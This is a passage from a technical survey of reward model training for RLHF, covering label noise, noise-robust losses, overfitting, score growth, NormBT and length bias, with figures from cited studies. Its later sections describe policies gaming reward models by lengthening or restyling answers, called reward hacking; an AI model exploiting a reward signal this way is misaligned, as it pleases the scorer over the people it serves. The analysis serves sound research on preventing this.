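The uncorrected reward model scored higher than the corrected ones on the original validation set. That set contained the same kinds of labelling errors as the training data, so a model could score higher by reproducing them. On pairs relabelled by GPT-4, the uncorrected model's accuracy fluctuated, while the corrected models were stable and better overall. Choosing a reward model by accuracy on the original labels would therefore have favoured the uncorrected model, even though it was worse.

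The corrections also made policy training more stable. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence eventually rose rapidly and erratically when PPO used the uncorrected reward model, but it rose steadily with the corrected models. GPT-4 judged the policies trained with the corrected models clearly better on harmful prompts, but the improvement on ordinary requests was smaller.

*RLTHF* (2025) used a simpler version, with one reward model instead of ten. It flipped 25% of labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of labels in TL;DR, the Reddit summarisation dataset. Policies trained with DPO on the flipped labels improved more than policies trained on the original labels.

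Mistaken labels and minority opinions both produce a negative preference strength, so neither method can distinguish them. Ten models trained on the same data from the same starting network also share biases, so most of them can rank a correctly labeled pair the wrong way. GPT-4's agreement is reassuring only where GPT-4 does not share those biases.

### Why accuracy can survive flipped labels

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) deliberately flipped labels in four public datasets and tested the effect on reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. It concluded that performance was unaffected until 30–40% of the labels were flipped.

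Their figures are less reassuring than that. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. A model that falls from 70% accuracy to 55%, for example, keeps 79% of its accuracy but loses three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a moderate decline on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 0.843 to 0.757 when half of the training labels were replaced with random ones. About half of those random labels would have been right by chance, so only about a quarter of all the labels were wrong.

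What changed more consistently was confidence. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. The reason is simple. If people prefer response a with probability p and a share η of labels is flipped at random, the probability that a label favours a is

(1 − η)p + η(1 − p)

If a is preferred with probability p = 0.9 and a fraction η = 0.3 of the labels are flipped, the labels favor a with probability 0.66. The fitted score difference falls from 2.2 to about 0.66, but a still scores higher. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so with enough data it does not change until half the labels are flipped. With limited data it falls sooner, because the preference is harder to detect. In this example the probability exceeds 0.5 by 0.16 instead of 0.4, so detecting the preference takes roughly six times as many comparisons.

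Dividing every score by three has the same effect on the optimal policy as tripling the KL coefficient β. By shrinking the scores, random flips therefore weaken the push towards better responses without reversing it.

Real labelling errors follow patterns. The lowest-strength pairs in the 2024 experiment consistently contradicted the rest of the data, so a model trained on them alone learned reversed preferences. In the full dataset, the other pairs outweighed them. But if labellers usually prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, most labels on such pairs will be wrong, and collecting more of these comparisons will strengthen the reward model's preference for the wrong answer. Experiments that flip labels at random don't reveal this problem.

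### Noise-robust training in 2026

Three methods from 2026 build corrections for noise into training. The simplest to apply to ordinary comparisons is the loss that Wang, Liu and colleagues derive by inverting the formula for random flips. If Δ is the score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, the loss is

−log[(e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)], where a = η / (1 − η)

At a = 0 this is the Bradley-Terry loss. The two losses differ on pairs where the model scores the rejected response much higher than the chosen one. At Δ = −5, the Bradley-Terry loss has a gradient of 0.99, close to its maximum, while the new loss with η = 0.2 has a gradient of only 0.02, so such a label has little effect on the model.

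They tested reward models by best-of-20 sampling, with GPT-5 comparing each selected response with the reference policy's default output. On HH-RLHF with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the ordinary reward model's win rate was 63.4%, and it fell to 43.9% when they flipped 40% of the labels. With the new loss, the win rate was 67.6% on the original labels and 58.2% after the flips.

If each pair has one right answer, as the proof assumes, setting η too high does no harm in theory. But with η = 0.4, the loss pushes the predicted preference towards certainty even when people really split 60–40 on a pair, so it is a poor choice for contested questions.

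SelectiveRM, the method in the May 2026 paper that produced the noise table, drops doubtful labels during training. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching one distribution to another with the smallest total penalty. Here it matches the labelled responses to the model's predictions. The penalty for matching a label to a prediction is larger if the two responses differ in meaning, as measured by a frozen language model's features, or if the label and the prediction disagree.

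Ordinary optimal transport has to match every label, including the wrong ones. SelectiveRM uses partial transport, which matches only a fraction κ of the labels and leaves out those that match worst. Suppose four of five similar responses are labeled "good" and the fifth is labeled "bad". If the model predicts "good" for all five, the fifth label is the worst match, and partial transport with κ = 0.8 leaves it out. Pan and colleagues set κ to one minus Cleanlab's estimate of the noise rate.

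The method can fail when similar responses deserve opposite labels. The replies proposing 10 AM and 2 PM might differ by a single word, so a correct label could look like an outlier. The paper acknowledges that the method depends on clean labels being more consistent with meaning than noisy ones.

CleanRM, an October 2026 method from several of the same researchers, keeps all the labels but corrects how they affect the loss. It uses a small set of trusted labels, 5% of the training data in the main experiments, to estimate the chance that each response's label is flipped. It again uses optimal transport, this time to match the corrected labels to the trusted ones. If a response's label has a 20% chance of being flipped in either direction, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss for the observed label minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. Averaged over possible flips, the corrected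 loss equals the loss on the true label.

In Pan and colleagues' comparison on PKU-SafeRLHF, the reward model explained 65% of the variance in the clean test labels with ordinary training, 77% with SelectiveRM and 80% with CleanRM. They then used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy against each reward model. The policy's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 0.665 with ordinary reward model training, 0.727 with SelectiveRM and 0.794 with CleanRM. On HelpSteer, estimating a single flip rate for the whole dataset instead of a separate one for each response cut the explained variance from 34% to 10%.

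CleanRM used trusted labels, unlike SelectiveRM, and the researchers simulated the noise in both papers. Both methods learn from good-or-bad labels on single responses, and Pan and colleagues leave the extension to pairs of responses for future work.

### Choosing what to collect

There is little direct evidence on whether to collect more prompts or more pairs per prompt, because Aouad and colleagues varied only the number of prompts. Extra pairs probably bring diminishing returns, since the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses carry no more information than about 18 independent yes-or-no answers. New prompts also extend coverage if they resemble what users will ask.

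The relevance of preference data can matter more than the amount. Shen and colleagues found that 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, the strongest dataset on RewardBench's safety category, outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Depending on the model, 10–25% of HH-RLHF gave over 95% of the full dataset's accuracy, whereas PKU-SafeRLHF needed at least half. Before buying more labels, a team can run the same check by training on a quarter of its data and comparing the result with training on all of it. In the study, choosing pairs with dissimilar responses helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to the larger ones.

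**On-policy or borrowed responses.** Borrowed comparisons cost less than new ones, but training on them does not determine how the reward model scores responses unlike those in the labelled pairs. Wang and colleagues found that as PPO changed the policy, the reward model became worse at distinguishing between the policy's responses to the same prompt. Before each training step, their remedy, MetaRM, temporarily adjusts the reward model to spread apart its scores for unlabelled responses from the current policy. It then uses the adjusted model to compute the update from the original comparisons.

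GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with MetaRM to one trained with ordinary PPO on 65% of helpfulness prompts, and preferred the ordinary PPO policy on 5%. The gains lasted for three rounds on dialogue and four on summaries, then partly reversed. These results only indirectly support covering the policy's own responses, because MetaRM widens score differences without learning which response people prefer. Labels on fresh on-policy pairs provide that information.

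**Soft or hard labels.** Smoothing every label equally does little, because it shrinks the scores further without correcting any errors. Smoothing with α has the same effect on the average loss as flipping a share α of the labels at random. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' tests on HH-RLHF and TL;DR, smoothing raised the average win rate from 75.5% to 75.7% for one model and from 63.9% to 65.0% for another. On UltraFeedback, it lowered the win rate for both models tested.

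Targeted softening has better support. In the 2024 experiments, it helped on probable mistakes and on the strongest preferences, where it slowed overfitting, but it had almost no effect on near-ties. When several people have judged a pair, the share of votes for each response is a better soft label than any fixed α because it reflects how much they agreed, whether they split 60–40 or were nearly unanimous.

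## Fit the reward model without overfitting or runaway scores

Good comparisons can still produce a bad reward model if the fitting goes wrong. The model may start to memorise individual comparisons after a single pass through the data. Its scores may drift or keep growing after their accuracy stops improving. It may also learn very little from pairs of nearly identical responses, where a small mistake often matters most. These faults all stem from the Bradley-Terry loss, and each is fairly easy to fix.

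### Why one pass is usually the limit

According to Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2025), most teams train a reward model for only one epoch, a single pass through the comparisons. After that, the loss on held-out comparisons often starts to rise. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) explain why in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, using an example with only three possible responses.

Suppose three responses, A, B and C, have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare A with B 1,000 times, but A with C only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A should win each comparison with probability 0.73. The 1,000 comparisons give an estimated gap between A and B close to the true value of 1, but C's score depends on a single vote.

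With probability 0.27, C wins that vote. The only term in the loss that involves C is then −log σ(r(C) − r(A)), which keeps shrinking as C's score rises. No other comparison limits C's score, so its fitted lead over A grows without bound. A policy optimised hard against these scores will choose C and earn a true reward of 0.

If A wins the vote, the model ranks the pair correctly, but the gap still grows without limit. New labellers would choose C 27% of the time, and each of those choices adds more to the loss as the gap widens. The expected loss on fresh comparisons of A and C is 0.58 at the true gap of 1, 0.86 at a gap of 3, and 2.69 at a gap of 10. Accuracy stays the same because A still scores higher. A reward model can therefore overfit, with its validation loss rising, while its validation accuracy doesn't change.

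Most responses in real preference data, like C, appear in only one comparison or ranking. If ten mediocre responses each face A once, there is a 96% chance that at least one wins, and optimisation favours whichever response has the highest score. Neural networks are somewhat protected because they score similar responses similarly, but a large one can still fit individual pairs if it sees them often enough.

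Zhu and colleagues probably go too far in calling this the root cause of both overfitting and overoptimisation. Their example shows the effect of chance errors on rarely compared responses, and they concede that bias in the preference data may also contribute.

Stopping early helps keep a single comparison from having too much influence on the scores. If all scores start equal, one gradient step on the whole dataset gives each response a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. Suppose A beats B in 731 of 1,000 comparisons and loses its only comparison with C. The net wins are 461 for A, −462 for B and 1 for C, so the loss to C hardly affects the scores. The drawback is that these scores also depend on how often labellers saw a response. A response that wins 5,100 of 10,000 comparisons has 200 net wins and outranks one that wins 90 of 100, which has 80. Real training takes many steps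 per epoch, so this result explains why early stopping helps but doesn't determine exactly when to stop.

Responses can also repeat within a single epoch, because one ranking yields many overlapping pairs. To address this, InstructGPT's reward model was trained on all of a prompt's pairs in one step. Lambert adds that averaging the losses over each prompt's pairs stops long rankings from outweighing short ones.

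### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues' remedy lets the reward model revise its own training labels. Each label y starts at 1 for the response that the labeller chose. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Train for an epoch on the current labels, with the loss −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the labeller's choice.
2. Use the updated model to predict p again for every pair.
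3. Replace each label y with (1 − γ)y + γp, where γ controls how quickly the labels change.

The language model experiments used γ = 0.7. If the model has learned nothing about a pair and keeps predicting 0.5, the label falls from 1 to 0.65, then to 0.55 and 0.51, so the pair soon stops pushing the scores apart. If many similar comparisons have led the model to predict 0.9, the label only falls to 0.93.

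The method depends on how quickly the scores change relative to the labels. For responses that labellers compare often, the scores reach the observed win rate before the labels change much. But for rarely compared responses, the labels reach one half before the scores move far, so C would end up with a score close to A's instead of an infinite lead.

Smoothing can also reinforce a mistake. If the model gives a correct label a probability of only 0.2, the new label is 0.44, which slightly favours the worse response. Zhu and colleagues found that bad labels at some epochs could hurt the model, so at the end of each epoch they restored the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

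The method still needs a stopping point. Zhu and colleagues proved that its only stable end state has every label at one half and every score equal, so training for long enough would erase everything the model had learned. They also designed a version in which the true rewards are a stable end state, but it performed worse and overfitted in preliminary experiments.

They tested the main version on HH-RLHF prompts. A 6-billion-parameter gold model relabelled the comparisons, and they trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels. With the ordinary loss, the models began to overfit after one or two epochs. With iterative smoothing, the held-out loss kept falling until it levelled off.

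They then used PPO to train a 125-million-parameter policy against the best checkpoint of each reward model. The gold reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward models but kept rising with the smoothed ones. Since the ordinary models already had early stopping, smoothing helped beyond what early stopping provided. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, so the penalty did little to hide the reward models' flaws. On TL;DR, the two kinds of reward model differed only slightly in held-out loss and accuracy, but the policies trained against them differed significantly in gold reward.

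These tests used a policy that is tiny by current standards and labels from a gold model. They therefore provide evidence that soft labels protect against chance errors, but little evidence on whether soft labels also protect against labellers' systematic mistakes.

### Scores with no fixed zero

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, points out that adding any function c(x) of the prompt to the scores therefore changes no predicted preference. A reward model could score every answer to a coding question near 20 and every poem near −5 without increasing its loss.

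These offsets make comparing scores across prompts meaningless, for example to find the prompts on which a policy does badly. In theory, they don't harm policy training. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β), and an offset changes that factor equally for every response to the prompt, so it cancels out. In practice, PPO's value function has to learn the offsets, and its errors add noise to the updates. GRPO removes the offsets by subtracting the average score of several responses to the same prompt.

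A small penalty can fix the zero point. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), which trains a 4-billion-parameter reward model for mathematical reasoning, uses the loss

−log σ(r₁ − r₂) + λ(r₁ + r₂)²

where r₁ is the score of the preferred response and r₂ that of the rejected one. Take scores of 101.5 and 100.5. Their sum is 202, so at λ = 0.01 the penalty is 408. Shifting them to 0.5 and −0.5 removes the penalty and leaves the Bradley-Terry loss at 0.31.

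The paper reports that the penalty helps separate good solutions from bad ones. This makes sense when scores from many prompts are pooled, because differences between prompts no longer blur the two groups. But zero now means the midpoint of a typical pair for that prompt, so two excellent responses will both score close to zero, as will two terrible ones.

When a response appears in several pairs, a large λ would also shrink real differences in quality. Suppose three responses deserve scores of 2, 0 and −2. The first and second sum to 2, and the second and third to −2, so both pairs incur a penalty even though the three scores average zero. If a response appears in only one pair, the penalty does not limit the gap between the two scores at all, since 50 and −50 also sum to zero.

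### Scores that grow with the hidden state

The scores can also grow too large. The score η · φ(x, y) depends on the head's weights η and on both the direction and the norm (length) of the feature list φ, also called the hidden state. If the model already ranks a pair correctly, doubling the length of both hidden states doubles the gap between the scores. A gap of 1 becomes 2, and the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.13 even though the model has learned nothing new about the responses.

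Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, argue that this is the main reason reward models fail on unfamiliar text. Training spreads the norms widely, and on new responses the norm becomes unstable, so a response can get an extreme score for reasons largely unrelated to its quality. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty that pulls the sum of the scores in a training batch towards zero. The penalty discourages outliers because one extreme score shifts the whole sum, although equal and opposite extremes still cancel.

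To test it, they trained reward models on 51,200 pairs from UltraFeedback, with another reward model as the gold standard. They used four kinds of test data, which varied in whether the prompts were new and whether the responses came from models absent from the training data. The table shows the share of pairs that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model ranked correctly. The figures in the last two columns are converted from rank correlations.

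| Training loss | Same prompts and response models | New prompts | New prompts and response models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 85.0% | 85.3% | 79.4% |
| With sum-to-zero penalty | 85.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% |
| Hinge loss | 84.9% | 84.9% | 78.4% |
| Normalised scores | 82.7% | 83.0% | 76.4% |

The ordinary reward model did no worse on new prompts, but it did about six percentage points worse on responses from unfamiliar models. The penalty recovered about one of those points. More varied responses in the training data would probably help more, and Hong and colleagues recommend using many different language models to write them.

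The other two losses in the table are cruder ways to stop the growth. A hinge loss falls to zero once the gap reaches a set size. It did slightly better than the ordinary loss with some models and slightly worse with others. Normalisation removes the effect of the norm and did worse in every test. Hong and colleagues conclude that the norm carries some useful information, so restraining it gently works better than removing it.

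On RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle differences between responses, raising the penalty's weight from zero to 0.01 increased an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered its accuracy on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. The researchers considered this a good tradeoff because earlier work on RM-Bench had found that accuracy on hard pairs correlates best with the quality of the trained policy, while accuracy on easy pairs hardly correlates with it at all.

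Policy training gave some support for that view. The training used RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. The policy's gold reward stagnated in the second half of training with the ordinary 3-billion-parameter reward model but kept improving with the regularised one.

In another test, with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the policy trained with the regularised model had a length-controlled win rate of 9.02% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat quality, compared with 8.41% for the policy trained with the ordinary one. The paper's "7% increase" in win rate is relative, and the absolute increase is 0.6 percentage points. Response length differed much more, averaging 1,337 characters or tokens (the paper gives no unit) with the regularised model and 2,180 with the ordinary one.

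A later test found less benefit from the same penalty. In *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model averaged 72.23 on RewardBench with the penalty and 72.25 without it. The penalty looks more useful for controlling the scale of the scores than for improving the ranking.

### Why near-identical pairs teach little

Xie and colleagues show that the gradient on the score difference is only half of what determines the size of an update under the Bradley-Terry loss. This gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident, so textbook accounts say that the loss concentrates on pairs that are difficult for the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this "implicit hard-example mining".

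Let φ₁ and φ₂ be the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses, and let Δ = η · (φ₁ − φ₂) be the difference between their scores. The derivative of the loss −log σ(Δ) with respect to Δ has size 1 − σ(Δ), the prediction error. The derivative of Δ with respect to the head's weights is φ₁ − φ₂. By the chain rule, the size of the update to the head is

(1 − σ(Δ)) · ‖φ₁ − φ₂‖

This is the prediction error multiplied by the distance between the two representations. For the head the result is exact. For the network beneath it there is an upper bound of the same form, provided that responses with similar representations also react similarly to changes in the network's weights. The whole update is then at most

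(1 − σ(Δ)) · k · ‖φ₁ − φ₂‖, where k = √(1 + (L‖η‖)²)

and L measures how sharply that reaction can differ between nearby representations.

Suppose the model ranks two pairs wrongly, with Δ = −1 for both, so the prediction error is 0.73. One pair consists of a refusal of a harmful request and an answer to it, and the distance is 10. The other consists of two programs that differ by one character, and the distance is 0.5. The updates to the head have sizes 7.3 and 0.37. Even after the model ranks the first pair correctly, with Δ = 2, that pair still produces an update of 1.2, three times as large as the update from the programs, which the model still ranks wrongly.

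One of the paper's examples has two programs meant to return the largest prime factor of a number n. They are identical except that the correct one checks whether each candidate factor j is prime, while the other checks whether n is. A person who spots the difference has no doubt which program is better, but the model represents the two almost identically.

Xie and colleagues confirmed the pattern by grouping pairs with nearly equal prediction errors. Within each group, the gradient grew with the distance. RewardBench's Reasoning category, which contains many pairs of nearly identical programs, had the smallest distances and gradients.

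### The NormBT weight

Their correction, NormBT, multiplies the loss for each pair by a weight

w = μ / (‖φ₁ − φ₂‖ + ε)

where μ is a running average of the distance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. After each batch, μ becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the batch's average distance. Training treats w as a fixed number, so the model cannot lower its loss by changing the distances. If μ is 5, the two pairs in the example above get weights of 0.5 and 10, and both now produce an update of about 3.7. The method is cheap because the hidden states are already available from scoring the responses.

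The running average μ is essential. Distances change during training, and without μ the average weight changes with them, which acts like an unplanned change in the learning rate. When Xie and colleagues removed μ, the average RewardBench score fell to 67.78, well below the score with the ordinary loss.

The experiments covered two base models, Gemma (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), each trained separately on two datasets of 80,000 pairs. NormBT raised accuracy on Reasoning in all four cases, by 3.3 to 7.6 percentage points and 5.3 on average. The table compares NormBT with simpler remedies, using Gemma trained on Unified-Feedback, a collection of several public preference datasets.

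| Training loss | Reasoning | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 75.41 | 72.25 |
| Label smoothing | 72.28 | 69.95 |
| Margin inside the loss | 72.98 | 71.23 |
| Margin as a weight | 78.09 | 72.53 |
| Sum-to-zero penalty | 74.40 | 72.23 |
| Gradient clipping | 77.96 | 72.69 |
| NormBT | 80.71 | 73.57 |
| NormBT with label smoothing | 80.96 | 73.46 |

Small differences in this table may be due to chance. When Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison between NormBT and the ordinary loss with five random seeds and half the data, NormBT gained 5.16 points on Reasoning, with a standard error of 2.13. That implies a standard error of almost five points when each method is run only once. The gain from NormBT is still credible because it appeared in all four settings and again on average over the seeds, but the 2.6-point gain from gradient clipping, which limits the size of the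 whole batch's update, lacks this support.

NormBT also did better on harder benchmarks. The average score rose from 30.1 to 34.2 on RewardBench 2, and overall accuracy from 57.9 to 59.0 on RM-Bench, where both models ranked only about three in ten of the hard pairs correctly. In best-of-n sampling with up to 402 responses per prompt, a 7-billion-parameter gold model gave higher scores to the responses NormBT selected. Xie and colleagues did not train a policy against the NormBT reward model.

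NormBT relies on small distances indicating difficult but meaningful pairs. Small distances can also come from near-duplicates, whose labels are close to random because labellers have nothing to choose between. A weight of 10 magnifies that noise tenfold. The datasets in the experiments were fairly clean, and the researchers had excluded pairs with identical ratings. On a dataset like HH-RLHF, where perhaps a quarter of the labels are doubtful, a team should remove near-duplicates before using NormBT, and capping the weight would be a sensible precaution.

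### What label smoothing and margins can fix

Label smoothing is the simplest way to stop scores from growing without bound. With a smoothing constant α, the prediction error in the gradient changes from 1 − σ(Δ) to 1 − α − σ(Δ). At α = 0.1, the error reaches zero when the predicted probability is 0.9, so the score gap Δ for an isolated pair settles at log 9, or about 2.2.

In the three-response example, smoothing would therefore replace C's infinite lead over A with a lead of 2.2. The policy would still prefer C, so this only limits the damage. Iterative smoothing does better here because it reduces the gap almost to zero for responses with little evidence, while ordinary smoothing treats every pair alike. Smoothing also weakens updates that are already small, which may be why it did so badly on Reasoning. Once NormBT had corrected the imbalance between pairs, adding smoothing did no harm.

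Margin losses take into account how much better one response is than the other. If labellers rated the two responses 5 and 2, the margin m is 3, and the loss becomes −log σ(r₁ − r₂ − m). A score gap of 3 now gives the same loss as a tie would without the margin, so training pushes the scores further apart. This is useful if the ratings are reliable, but it adds to the score growth that the regularisers are meant to limit. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues for letting the margin differ from pair to pair because the difference in quality between role-play responses varies considerably.

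The evidence for margins is weak. Lambert recounts that Meta used them for Llama 2 but dropped them for Llama 3 after their benefit diminished with scale. Xie and colleagues found that a margin inside the loss lowered the RewardBench average for both base models, possibly because the models overfitted to noisy ratings. Using the margin as a weight instead, m · −log σ(r₁ − r₂), avoids the push towards larger reward gaps. This did somewhat better on Reasoning but had little effect on the average.

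### Settings and curves to check

One epoch is a sensible default, but the learning rate matters as much, because the two together determine how far the scores can move. Hong and colleagues used batches of 128 pairs, with learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, 3 × 10⁻⁶ for 3 billion and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for 7 to 8 billion. Changing the loss usually changes the size of the gradients, so anyone comparing two losses should tune the learning rate separately for each. Xie and colleagues did this, but they trained with stochastic gradient descent, so their settings will not carry over to the Adam optimisers more common for language models.

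Zhu and colleagues measured validation loss every 100 steps. With batches of 128, that gives about 12 readings in one pass over HH-RLHF, enough to see where the loss starts to rise. If validation loss rises while accuracy holds steady, the ranking is intact but the scores have become overconfident, and an earlier checkpoint or softer labels should help. If accuracy falls as well, the model is learning rankings that don't generalise, and a lower learning rate or more varied data is the better remedy. The set used to pick the checkpoint should be separate from the one used to report the result, and it should include responses from models that contributed nothing to the training data, because accuracy dropped most on those.

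Teams need to track the range of the reward model's scores separately from its accuracy. They can score the same few hundred responses at every checkpoint and plot the mean and spread of the scores, along with the norms of the hidden states. If the spread keeps growing after accuracy has levelled off, the model is becoming more confident without becoming more accurate.

The range of scores also affects the next stage, because the KL coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of KL divergence. In the logs of Hong and colleagues' policy training, scores ranged over roughly six points with the ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model and two with the regularised one. The same β is a much heavier penalty relative to the regularised model's scores, so β needs retuning whenever the reward model's loss or regularisation changes. Padding, the filler that makes all the texts in a batch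 equally long, can also distort scores. Hong and colleagues avoided this by scoring responses one at a time. A quick test for the problem is to score a response alone and then in a batch of mixed lengths.

Training with several seeds shows whether an apparent improvement is larger than the variation between runs. Hong and colleagues used four seeds, and Xie and colleagues used five. The spread across seeds is worth measuring on unfamiliar responses as well as on the validation set, because reward models whose scores agree on familiar data can differ sharply on other data.

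## Keep the reward model from rewarding length, style and other side features

Changes to the loss can keep a reward model's scores from growing too large, but they do not determine which properties of a response earn high scores. The model can still learn to reward length, as in the earlier example, as well as bold type, bullet points, a confident tone or agreement with the user.

### How a small imbalance becomes a strong incentive

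In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of length in three datasets. WebGPT contains people's judgements of long answers to questions, Stack contains technical answers from Stack Exchange ranked by votes, and RLCD contains dialogues with machine-generated labels. The researchers used 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models for both the reward models and the policies, and trained the policies with PPO.

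| Dataset | How often the longer response wins | Correlation of reward with length | Policy's average length before and after PPO (tokens) | Share of reward gain left at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

For the last column, Singhal and colleagues grouped responses by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards within each band. On WebGPT, 98% of the reward gain came from moving to longer responses. Stack looks better partly because its responses were already close to the length limit.

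WebGPT had the weakest imbalance and the strongest effect, partly because optimisation amplifies small differences in reward. If a reward model scored two WebGPT answers only by which was longer, the Bradley-Terry model would give the longer one a lead of log(0.557/0.443), or 0.23. At the KL coefficient in these experiments, 0.04, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the longer answer by e^(0.23/0.04), or about 300.

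The reward models also exaggerated the imbalance. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs through training and found that the models' predictions stayed close to 50/50 on most of them. The confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer response. A small set of easy, length-biased pairs therefore seems to have shaped the scores. A policy can also change the length of its answers more easily than their correctness. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call such traits "survivor features" because they survive when a single score has to represent truthfulness, tone, safety and everything else people care about.

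Singhal and colleagues tested how much length alone could achieve by replacing the reward model with the formula 1 − |length/L − 1|, which peaks at a target length L. The resulting policies beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, while policies trained with the learned reward models did so in 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges were language models, which may rate long answers more highly, but this bias cannot explain the whole result, because taking the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48%, 57% and 52% of comparisons.

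Attempts to limit length during PPO helped only partly. Tripling the KL coefficient cut the average WebGPT response from 230 tokens to 120, but the judges preferred the ordinary PPO policy 55% of the time. With a length penalty, the reward did not rise on two of the three datasets.

Balancing the comparisons so that longer and shorter responses won equally often gave mixed results. On Stack, the policy's responses became shorter than the starting model's and beat the ordinary PPO policy's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, and on RLCD, the correlation with length fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62.

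The bias is still easy to reproduce. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with the ordinary loss on 40,000 comparisons. They tested it on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. Its scores had a 0.488 correlation with length, and it ranked only 33.6% of the pairs correctly. The correlation isn't directly comparable with the 2023 figures, which came from several responses to the same prompt. A result from a 2-billion-parameter model is also weak evidence about the largest reward models now in use.

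### What the comparisons cannot settle

More comparisons of the same kind may not help. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple proof. Let S be the difference in quality between two responses and A the difference in some side feature. Suppose the preferred response wins with probability σ(aS + bA). If S and A always rise and fall together in the data, a model with a = 1 and b = 0 can fit the labels exactly as well as one with a = 0 and b = 1. The two models score responses differently only when the policy starts producing the side feature without the quality.

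Real data are less extreme, but a reward model still needs information or assumptions beyond the labels to distinguish wanted features from unwanted ones. The remedies differ mainly in what they assume.

### Give length its own score

The most direct option is to name the unwanted feature. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two output heads, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). The Bradley-Terry loss applies to their sum, and two further terms separate them:

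length term = |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

orthogonality term = |W_Q · W_L|

Here ρ is the correlation across a training batch, and W_Q and W_L are the weights of the two heads. The length term makes r_L correlate with length and reduces the correlation between r_Q and length, while the orthogonality term makes the heads use different directions in the hidden state. Normalising the weights prevents the quality head from satisfying both terms by shrinking its weights to zero. After training, the engineer discards r_L and optimises the policy against r_Q.

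They tested it with a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model and 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, and accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Splitting the test pairs by length gives a less flattering picture:

| Reward model | Accuracy when the better response is longer | Accuracy when the better response is shorter |
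|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

Most of the gap remained after the correlation disappeared, possibly because the batch mixes prompts. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so a reward model can lower all its scores on prompts that call for long answers while still scoring the longer answer to each one higher, which removes the correlation over the whole batch. The split is therefore a better check than the correlation, and the only extra work is counting tokens.

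ODIN improved the trained policies. Chen and colleagues trained policies with PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm with no value function, and compared them at similar response lengths so that a judge's preference for length could not decide the outcome. GPT-4 rated the ODIN policies higher with both algorithms at average lengths of 210 tokens or more. Eight college students also preferred the ODIN policies to policies trained with an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty, at three average lengths between about 220 and 265 tokens.

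ODIN handles only length, and extending it to other features requires measuring each one during training. It also doesn't distinguish useful length from padding, so if a thorough explanation deserves a higher score partly because it covers more, the quality head loses some of that signal.

### Add pairs in which style carries no information

Liu and colleagues assume that an unwanted feature works the same way whatever the prompt. Their method, RRM, adds comparisons that use responses written for other prompts. Suppose a user asks about tax, and the dataset also contains a recipe in bold type and a poem in plain type. Neither answers the question, so RRM labels them a tie, and bold type gets no extra reward. RRM labels a plain answer about tax as better than the bold recipe because only the answer is on topic.

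Each original comparison is grouped with two others, which gives six responses and 15 pairs for its prompt. One pair is the original, eight set a relevant response against an irrelevant one, and six are ties between irrelevant responses. The 14 new labels need no human annotation, but training on all the pairs means processing 15 times as many. The method also assumes that a response that lost its original comparison is still better than an irrelevant one.

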